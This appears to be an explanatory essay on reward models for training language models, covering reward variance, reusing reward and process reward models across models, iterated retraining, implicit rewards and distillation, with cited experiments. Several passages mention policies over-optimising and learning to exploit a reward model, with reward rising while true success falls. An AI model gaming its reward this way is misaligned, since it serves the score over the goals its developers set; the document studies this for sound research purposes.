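$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

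Here $\bar r(x)$ is the model's average score on the prompt. To see why the variance matters, imagine a very simple policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer, where the answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, move the policy in the direction that raises the average score fastest. Without a KL penalty, each number changes at the rate

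$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

If all the likely answers score close to the average, training changes the model slowly. An excellent answer that the model almost never writes doesn't help much, because its probability $\pi(y)$ multiplies the rate of change.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in general. The time that training takes to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

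$$\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

For example, suppose a reward model is trained mainly on a weak language model's answers and scores half of them −0.9 and half 0.9. The variance of its scores is 0.81. A stronger model writes only good answers, which the reward model scores 0.88 or 0.92 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.0004, about 2,000 times lower. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is about 13 times longer, even if the answers scored 0.92 really are much better. The variance is so low because most of the reward model's range separates good answers from bad ones, which the stronger model doesn't write.

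The best reward model depends on the language model being trained. The proof uses two excellent answers and two reward models. The first reward model gives a high score to the first answer and the same low score to everything else, and the second does the same for the other answer. A language model that sometimes writes the first answer but hardly ever writes the second learns quickly from the first reward model and can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. If it is instead the first answer that the language model hardly ever writes, it learns faster from the second reward model. The theorem applies to the simple policies with one number per answer.

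These results concern how quickly a model learns from a reward. The definition of transfer that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use for robots assumes that the target agent finds the best policy, so a correct reward counts as transferring even if it is slow to learn from. In practice, developers train language models for a limited time, partly because long training leads to over-optimisation.

### Training a reward model on other models' answers

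Razin and colleagues also measured the effect of training reward models on answers from other models. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and a separate reward model in place of people. They trained five reward models on data in which the policy had written all, some or none of the answers. They also tested the true reward and a version with the scores squeezed together, which keeps the ranking perfect but lowers the variance.

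| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

A reward model trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of such answers but only 59% of the policy's. Most of this gap probably arises because one policy's answers to a prompt are similar to each other and therefore hard to rank. Even a reward model trained entirely on the policy's answers reached only 66% on them. The effect of training on other models' answers is better estimated by the drop from 66% to 59%, along with a halving of the variance. Training on an equal mix of the two sources avoided most of the loss.

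During the first pass through the training prompts, the squeezed reward improved the policy's true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, training with some learned reward models even raised the true reward more than training with the true reward itself. Across the five learned reward models and the squeezed reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. A measure that combined variance with accuracy on both kinds of answers had the highest correlation, 0.94. The exact correlations mean little because there were only six rewards, and the researchers designed one of them to have a low variance. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the true reward stopped rising sooner under inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell.

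They then used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. As the theory predicts, different language models did best with different reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, gave rewards with the highest variance for every language model. Those rewards also rose fastest during training, but RM-Gemma-2B was too inaccurate to produce the best results. The most accurate reward model didn't always produce the best results either.

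Low score variance might explain why the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 were so bad for training despite being so good at choosing answers. A simple test would be to compare the variance of their scores on Tulu's answers with the variance of the Tulu-based reward models' scores on the same answers.

### Errors that help one model and not another

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) follow up this work in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by asking which mistakes in a reward do harm. Mistakes about answers the policy almost never writes have hardly any effect on training. Scoring a below-average answer too low is usually harmless too, because training makes that answer rarer anyway.

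Some mistakes in the reward model even speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is about −0.82. By the formula for $\theta_y$, the mediocre answer's number grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 and the excellent one's at 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018, about 90 times slower. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer nearly every time and has little chance of discovering the excellent one. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer's number grows. Shang and colleagues prove that, when the excellent answer is rare enough, this mistake can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time.

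The benefit depends on the starting policy. A second model that never writes the excellent answer would learn nothing from the mistaken reward, but the true reward would at least have taught it to write the mediocre one. A reward model tuned to train one model well may therefore contain mistakes that hinder another's training.

An experiment with written rules shows a similar dependence on the starting policy. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to follow two instructions at once. One such instruction was to start the answer with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model, giving half marks for following only one could lead it to learn just the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work. Which instructions are easy may differ between language models,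 so the better choice of reward could differ too.

Shang and colleagues also tried to predict which reward models would train a language model well. Their measure ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average score, so the same reward model gets a different accuracy for each language model. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models from three families. It usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Even with access to the new model's answers, developers can't yet reliably pick the best reward model without running the training.

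### Retraining on fresh answers

A language model also changes during its own training, so a reward model can become outdated even if the base model stays the same. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, cite Meta's work on Llama 2 for this problem. Reinforcement learning changes the model's answers, and a reward model trained on older answers quickly loses accuracy. In one standard setup they describe, PPO more than doubled the average length of the answers. To limit the loss of accuracy, Meta kept collecting comparisons of its latest models' answers and retraining its reward models.

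Anthropic did the same for an early assistant in 2022. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that Anthropic's reward models had become unreliable for high-scoring answers because the data contained few of them. Each improved assistant wrote more high-scoring answers for people to compare. After updating the reward model, Anthropic restarted reinforcement learning from the original fine-tuned model instead of continuing from the latest assistant.

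Wolf and colleagues tested this cycle in simulation to compare ways of reusing old material. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters compared the answers in place of people, and the researchers trained a new reward model and policy.

Once the policy had moved far from its starting point, the true score collapsed with the first-round reward model but stayed positive with the fourth-round models. This held even for a fourth-round model trained only on the newest comparisons, so fresh answers helped without any increase in the amount of data. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best.

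Keeping the old reward models' training data was more useful than keeping the models themselves. Averaging the scores of all the reward models, or averaging their weights, did no better overall than using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, combining scores came close to pooling the data, but training was slower because several reward models had to score each answer. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

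Restarting each round from the original model, as in Anthropic's procedure, gave the most reliable results. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. These models are tiny by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may be different for large ones.

Lang and colleagues updated the reward model without collecting new comparisons from people, which are expensive. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from the trained policy and grouped those with the same meaning. If one group was large enough, they treated an answer from it as better than one from another group. They retrained the reward model on these artificial comparisons and the original ones, then retrained the policy. This raised the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated raters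 and from 55.1% to 57.4% with human raters. The method assumes that the most common answer is the best one, so it would reinforce any mistake that the policy makes consistently.

Developers can also prepare a reward model for changes in the language model it scores. Alibaba trained the reward model for its Qwen2.5 language models on answers from Qwen models at several stages of training. During reinforcement learning, it prioritized the prompts on which the scores varied most, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a model learns little from prompts whose scores vary little.

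### Reusing the checkpoint, the data or the recipe

A developer with a new language model can reuse the old reward model's checkpoint (the trained network itself), or reuse the preference data and training settings to build a new reward model on the new language model. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend taking the data and settings from a reward model that does well on the benchmark and using them to train a new one, rather than downloading its checkpoint.

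Reusing a reward model checkpoint saves little compute compared with what it takes to train the language model. In one set of experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, while one PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. A developer with enough compute to train the language model can therefore usually train a new reward model too. Human comparisons of texts are harder to replace, but they can be reused because they don't depend on any particular network.

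Old comparisons alone aren't enough, though, because they contain old models' answers. Razin and colleagues' results with mixed data and Wolf and colleagues' results with pooled data both support adding comparisons of the new model's answers to them. How many to add probably depends on how differently the two models write.

An old reward model checkpoint is more reasonable to use for choosing among a few finished answers. Only the order of the scores matters there, and the reward models that worked best for this in RewardBench 2 came from a different lineage than the language model. This evidence is limited to one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, but so many of their 16 answers were already correct that the choice among them showed little about the reward model.

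Some developers skip training a reward model and use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Raychev and colleagues compared such judges with ones they had trained to evaluate stories, using judges and policies of 4 billion parameters. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 961 Elo points with the trained judge and 476 with the general-purpose one. When the judges reasoned first, the trained judge again led to a higher peak, 803 points, but its policy then fell to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained with the general-purpose judge at that stage. The comparison is biased towards the trained judges because the same model produced their training labels and the final ratings. Raychev and colleagues also found that a judge from partway through training could train a better policy than the finished judge, despite being less accurate.

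*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) makes reuse the goal of training. Developers normally adapt a language model by changing its weights, and must do so again for each new base model. This method keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a separate reward. The reward adjusts the base model's probabilities using the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. In principle, the developer can apply the same reward to a different base model.

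However, the reward is fitted to the old model's faults. Suppose two answers should be equally likely, but the old model gives the first a probability of only 10%. With $\lambda = 1$, the method has to learn a reward about 2.2 points higher for the first answer to correct this. A new base model that already gives each answer 50% needs no correction, but the same reward would raise its probability for the first answer to 90%.

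## Step-by-step rewards that depend on the agent that produced them

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. Developers use these scores to drop bad lines of reasoning early or to give a language model more frequent feedback during training. The reward model has to score partial solutions, and a partial solution's chance of success can depend on which agent finishes it.

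### Scoring a step by trying to finish it

People can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, but this is slow and expensive. Many developers therefore use a language model to produce the labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, took partial solutions to mathematics problems and had the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct finish each one between 32 and 128 times. The label comes from the success rate:

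$$\hat q(\text{step}) = \frac{\text{completions that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions}}$$

A neural network then learns to predict such labels from the text. Like HOLD's estimated time to the goal, the success rate is a value function, so it reflects the abilities of the model that wrote the completions as well as the quality of the step. Zhao and colleagues point out that a correct step in a hard problem can get a low score because the model can't finish the solution. They also found many incorrect steps with scores above zero, because the model sometimes reached the right answer anyway.

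*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats a step's score as the probability that a particular language model will succeed from that point. The scorer's input doesn't identify the model that will continue, so its forecast is the same for every model.

### A shortcut that suits only one model

Suppose a problem can be solved by a hard shortcut or a long, safe route, both mathematically correct. The table shows how often each of two models reaches the right answer after starting each route.

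| First step | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard shortcut | 20% | 90% |
| Long safe route | 60% | 70% |

A scorer that has learned perfectly from the weak model gives the shortcut 0.2 and the safe route 0.6. If the strong model follows these scores, it takes the safe route and succeeds 70% of the time instead of 90%. The opposite mismatch is worse in this example, because the weak model takes the shortcut when it follows a scorer learned from the strong model, and succeeds 20% of the time instead of 60%.

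Sampling more completions from the same model wouldn't help, because the scorer is already accurate for that model. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help either, because the 0.6 would still rank above the 0.2.

The weak model's scores hurt the strong model only because the two models rank the steps differently. If the strong model were 20 percentage points better on both routes, those scores would be too low but would still rank the right route higher.

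### When the numbers are wrong

Some uses of a scorer require accurate probabilities as well as the right order. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)}$$

This gives the strong model 2 attempts on the shortcut and the weak model 21. If the weak model used the strong model's forecast, it would stop after 2 attempts and have a 36% chance of a correct answer.

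Park and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They compared the scores of a leading open process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with the success rates of six language models. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the average gap was 28 percentage points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 10 points for a Qwen model with 7 billion. Most of the errors were overestimates. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the gaps ranged from 24 to 51 points and were largest for two reasoning models, so the scores aren't always least accurate for the weakest model.

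When the original scores set the number of attempts, the small Llama model made about one attempt per MATH500 problem and got 23% right, compared with 48% when it made a fixed 64 attempts. Park and colleagues retrained the scorer's last layer on success rates from 500 other problems. With the new scores, the Llama model used 64% of the full number of attempts and got 46% right. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) gives another way to correct the probabilities, but warns that the corrected scores still depend on how well the original scorer ranks solutions.

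### When the order is wrong

Evidence on ranking is harder to interpret, because process reward models differ in more than which model completed the solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used several of them to guide searches by two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best.

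Search guided by the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers did poorly on MATH-500, sometimes worse than taking the language model's most common answer without a scorer. These scorers usually did better when they only chose among finished solutions. Liu and colleagues explain that if a scorer picks every step in unfamiliar solutions, it can trap the search in a bad line of reasoning.

A mismatch is not always harmful. Other scorers, from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series, worked well with both language models, although their training solutions came from Llama 2 and Qwen models. A scorer with 7 billion parameters even helped a language model with 72 billion. Better labels may explain part of the Qwen scorers' success, because a language model had been used to remove wrong steps labelled as right from their training data.

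The two RLHFlow scorers provide a cleaner comparison. Both are built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one was trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on solutions by a DeepSeek model. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used each scorer to choose among 64 solutions. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Single attempt | Scorer trained on Mistral's solutions | Scorer trained on DeepSeek's solutions |
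|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.6 | 30.2 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

With both 4 and 16 solutions, the scorer trained on Mistral's solutions was better for the Mistral model and worse for the smaller Llama model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the direction of the difference depended on the number of solutions.

The cause could be style as well as skill. Liu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model's solutions averaged 333 tokens and the Mistral model's averaged 237. With the same language model and search budget, search guided by the scorer trained on DeepSeek's solutions used nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the one trained on Mistral's. The DeepSeek-trained scorer had apparently learned to give higher scores to solutions similar in length to those it was trained on.

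### Separating two kinds of error

In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a scorer's error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score of a partial solution, $q_1$ the success rate of the model that completed the training solutions, and $q_2$ the success rate of the model that now uses the score:

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

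The difference $r - q_1$ is prediction error, which more data can reduce. The difference $q_1 - q_2$ comes from the change of model and remains even if the scorer predicts $q_1$ perfectly. When the strong model uses the weak model's scores, $q_1 - q_2$ is −0.7 for the shortcut and −0.1 for the safe route.

Qiao and colleagues trained a scorer for problems with images. On held-out problems of a familiar kind, with labels from the original source, its errors centred on zero. They then had a small, 2-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 16 times. For this model, the scores were too high on average, even on familiar kinds of problems, and the bias was larger on an unfamiliar test. The result for familiar problems is better evidence of a policy mismatch, because an unfamiliar test also increases ordinary prediction error.

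The proposed remedy combines several scorers and gives more weight to the lower scores. This suits a weak model that uses a strong model's forecasts. It would increase the error for a strong model that uses a weak model's forecasts, because those are already too low.

### A scorer that is one round out of date

Forecasts of how well a language model will do also become outdated as the model improves. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the current policy played 10,000 games, a scorer learned from those games how promising each action was, and a new policy trained on the scores. The new policy could also use the scorer during play by proposing 16 actions and taking the one with the highest score.

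| Policy | Success alone | Success with a scorer | Games the scorer learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 67.9% | Original policy |
| Round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | Original policy |
| Round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | Round 1 policy |
| Round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | Round 2 policy |

Forecasts about the previous policy were still useful. The first scorer even helped the round 1 policy more than it helped the policy it had learned from. Theory gives some reason to expect such forecasts to help. If a forecast is accurate, an agent that picks the highest-scoring action and then continues like the old policy does at least as well as the old policy. The strong model in the shortcut example also benefits from the weak model's scores. It succeeds 70% of the time, compared with the weak model's 60%, but it could have succeeded 90% of the time.

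The scorer doesn't stay useful if training continues against it. In one run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps while the process reward kept rising. Choudhury therefore retrains the scorer every round and penalises each policy for moving away from the previous one, whose games trained the scorer. The experiment can't show how much of the fall came from outdated forecasts and how much came from ordinary scorer errors that the policy learned to exploit.

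### Choosing a different model on purpose

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, deliberately use forecasts about another model, which they call the prover. They reward a step for progress, meaning the change in the prover's chance of success from before the step to after it. The model in training, called the base, also gets a reward for a correct final answer. The combined score of a step is

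$$Q_{\text{base}}(\text{step}) + \alpha \times \text{progress}_{\text{prover}}(\text{step})$$

where $Q_{\text{base}}$ is the base's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover.

Using the base as its own prover adds nothing in reinforcement learning, because the training update is the same as with the final reward alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can solve the problem about equally well before and after a step, whether the step is useful or only restates the question. Both kinds of step therefore show almost no progress. A very weak prover fails whichever step the base takes, so it shows no progress either. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the base with a strong prover's chance of success instead of its progress, the base learned only to rephrase the question.

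The base itself, given several attempts, is a convenient prover. Suppose the base succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another, a gap of 20 percentage points. With four attempts, it succeeds at least once 34% and 76% of the time, respectively, which widens the gap to 42 points. With 32 attempts, the rates are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than either 2 or 32.

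Extra attempts never change the order of the steps, but using a different model as the prover can. Suppose the strong model is the base in the shortcut example, and the prover is the weak model, which chooses each route half the time and so starts with a 40% chance of success. The prover's progress is −0.2 for the shortcut and +0.2 for the safe route. With $\alpha = 1$, the strong model's combined scores are 0.7 for the shortcut and 0.9 for the safe route, so it picks the safe route, which is the wrong one for it. It picks the shortcut only if $\alpha$ is below 0.5. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that the guaranteed improvement grows when the prover's progress varies more between the base's steps, and shrinks when the steps that are good for the prover differ from those that are good for the base.

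This risk comes from giving each step credit only for its own progress. Over a whole solution, progress adds up to the final result minus the starting forecast, so rewarding it is a form of potential-based shaping. If training also credited each step with all later progress, the choice of prover couldn't change which policy is best.

Weaker provers sometimes did better than stronger ones. For search with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the 27-billion-parameter model as its own prover. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model. All of these models came from one family and had the same fine-tuning data, so they probably ranked steps in similar ways. A prover from another family might more often rank steps differently from the base.

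### Rewards hidden in the difference between two models

Developers can also get step-by-step rewards without training a separate scorer. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward, up to a constant for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is its starting point and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The formula defines an implicit reward, which is positive for an answer that training made more likely. Because a language model assigns a probability to each token, the same ratio can be calculated for a single step.

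Yuan and colleagues prove what this ratio means for an unfinished solution. Up to any given point, it equals

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the starting model might finish the solution. To see why, replace $e^{r/\lambda}$ with the ratio of the two models' probabilities. In the average, the starting model's probability of each ending cancels, which leaves the trained model's probabilities of all the endings. These add up to one, so only the ratio for the part already written remains.

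The implicit reward therefore depends on both models. The trained model, including any mistakes it learned, determines which finished answers score well, while the starting model determines the forecast for unfinished ones. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the weak model is the starting point. With $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut scores 0.30 and the safe route 0.71. With $\lambda = 0.05$, they score 0.92 and 0.97. The order is the same as before in both cases, but a smaller $\lambda$ makes the score depend more on whether the starting model can ever succeed and less on how often it does.

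The approach needs less computation because it requires labels only for final answers. Yuan and colleagues calculate that labelling steps with trial completions took about 38.8 times as much. Their best implicit scorer, trained with DPO on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, also chose better solutions on average than their version of Math-Shepherd. It helped Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B as well as Llama 3.1 8B.

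When that scorer wrote its own solutions, it got only 26% of the problems right, compared with 45% for its starting model. So the difference between two models can be useful even when the trained model isn't worth copying. A scorer that chooses good solutions also may not judge individual steps well. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports that an implicit scorer averaged only about 24 or 25 out of 100 on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in a solution. Zhao and colleagues list a score of 61.9 for GPT-4o.

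### Using one pair's difference to train another model

In October 2026, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, tested which of these differences can train a new model. They took an "expert" and a "reference", calculated the log-ratio of their probabilities for each token that the new model wrote, and used it as the reward. In the ideal case, the new model's probabilities become

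$$\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}}{\pi_{\text{reference}}}$$

Ordinary distillation, which trains a new model to copy the expert, is the special case in which the reference is that model's starting point.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which initially averaged 18.4% on eight sets of competition mathematics problems. The gains are in percentage points.

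| Reference and expert | Main difference | Expert's lead over reference | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before and after training | Reinforcement learning | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-4B before and after training | Reinforcement learning | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Skywork-7B | Reinforcement learning | 42.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B before and after training | Fine-tuning on examples | 18.2 | 18.2 |
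| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Fine-tuning on examples | 33.0 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Size | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Size | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Mostly model generation | 16.6 | 8.2 |

Gains from training on the task transferred well. Even the small Qwen3-1.7B helped, and the larger model reached 28.2%, above its expert's 25.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that gains from size alone transfer weakly or not at all. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because Qwen3-8B was hardly better than Qwen3-4B, so there was almost no gain to transfer. Where the expert was clearly better, 38% to 49% of its advantage transferred, compared with 60% to 100% for task training. On programming problems, however, both size differences they tested made Qwen3-8B worse.

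The new model mattered just as much. Differences between Qwen3 models raised the scores of other Qwen3 models by 10 to 28 points, but changed the scores of three older Qwen2.5 models by only −2.5 to +2.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1.8% to nearly zero. When Qwen2.5-3B replaced the Qwen3 reference and the expert was still a Qwen3 model, the older models gained 2.3 to 6.7 points. The age gap was not a problem in the other direction, since both pairs based on Qwen2.5 worked well for Qwen3-8B.

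The distance between the models' probabilities didn't predict success. One possible reason for the failures is that a ratio can be large for text that neither source model would write. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and the expert gives it one in 10,000, the ratio is 100. Under the formula, a new model that uses this token 1% of the time would start using it about half the time. A reference similar to the new model should make this less likely, because its probabilities for the new model's text are more realistic. Such a reference also brings the method closer to copying the expert.

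### Checking only the final answer

A program can compute the reward without a forecast by comparing the final answer with a known correct one. The reward then doesn't depend on which model wrote the solution. In the shortcut example, the strong model would still learn to take the shortcut and the weak model to take the safe route, because each would be rewarded for its own successes.

The main drawback of training only on final results is slower learning. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, adding progress rewards let reinforcement learning reach the same accuracy with about a fifth or a sixth of the samples, and raised final accuracy by more than 7%. Models trained only on final results also produced less varied solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained this way solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning.

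On hard problems, a final check may provide no information. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and if all 16 fail, they get the same reward however close they came. A final check also can't guide a search partway through a solution, and it rewards right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no known answer to check against.

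Another option is to judge whether each step is correct, regardless of which model will finish the solution. Zhao and colleagues trained a process reward model that reasons about each step in words and runs code to check it. They still used trial completions to label the training data, but accepted a step if the chance of success after it was at least 80% of the chance before it. With the weak model's completions, that rule would wrongly reject the shortcut, because the success rate falls from 40% to 20%. The researchers therefore had a second language model judge the steps by reasoning, and discarded every solution on which the two methods disagreed, about 51% of the data. A scorer that judged only correctness would accept both the shortcut and the safe route, so it wouldn't push the strong model off the shortcut, but it also wouldn't help either model choose between the two routes.
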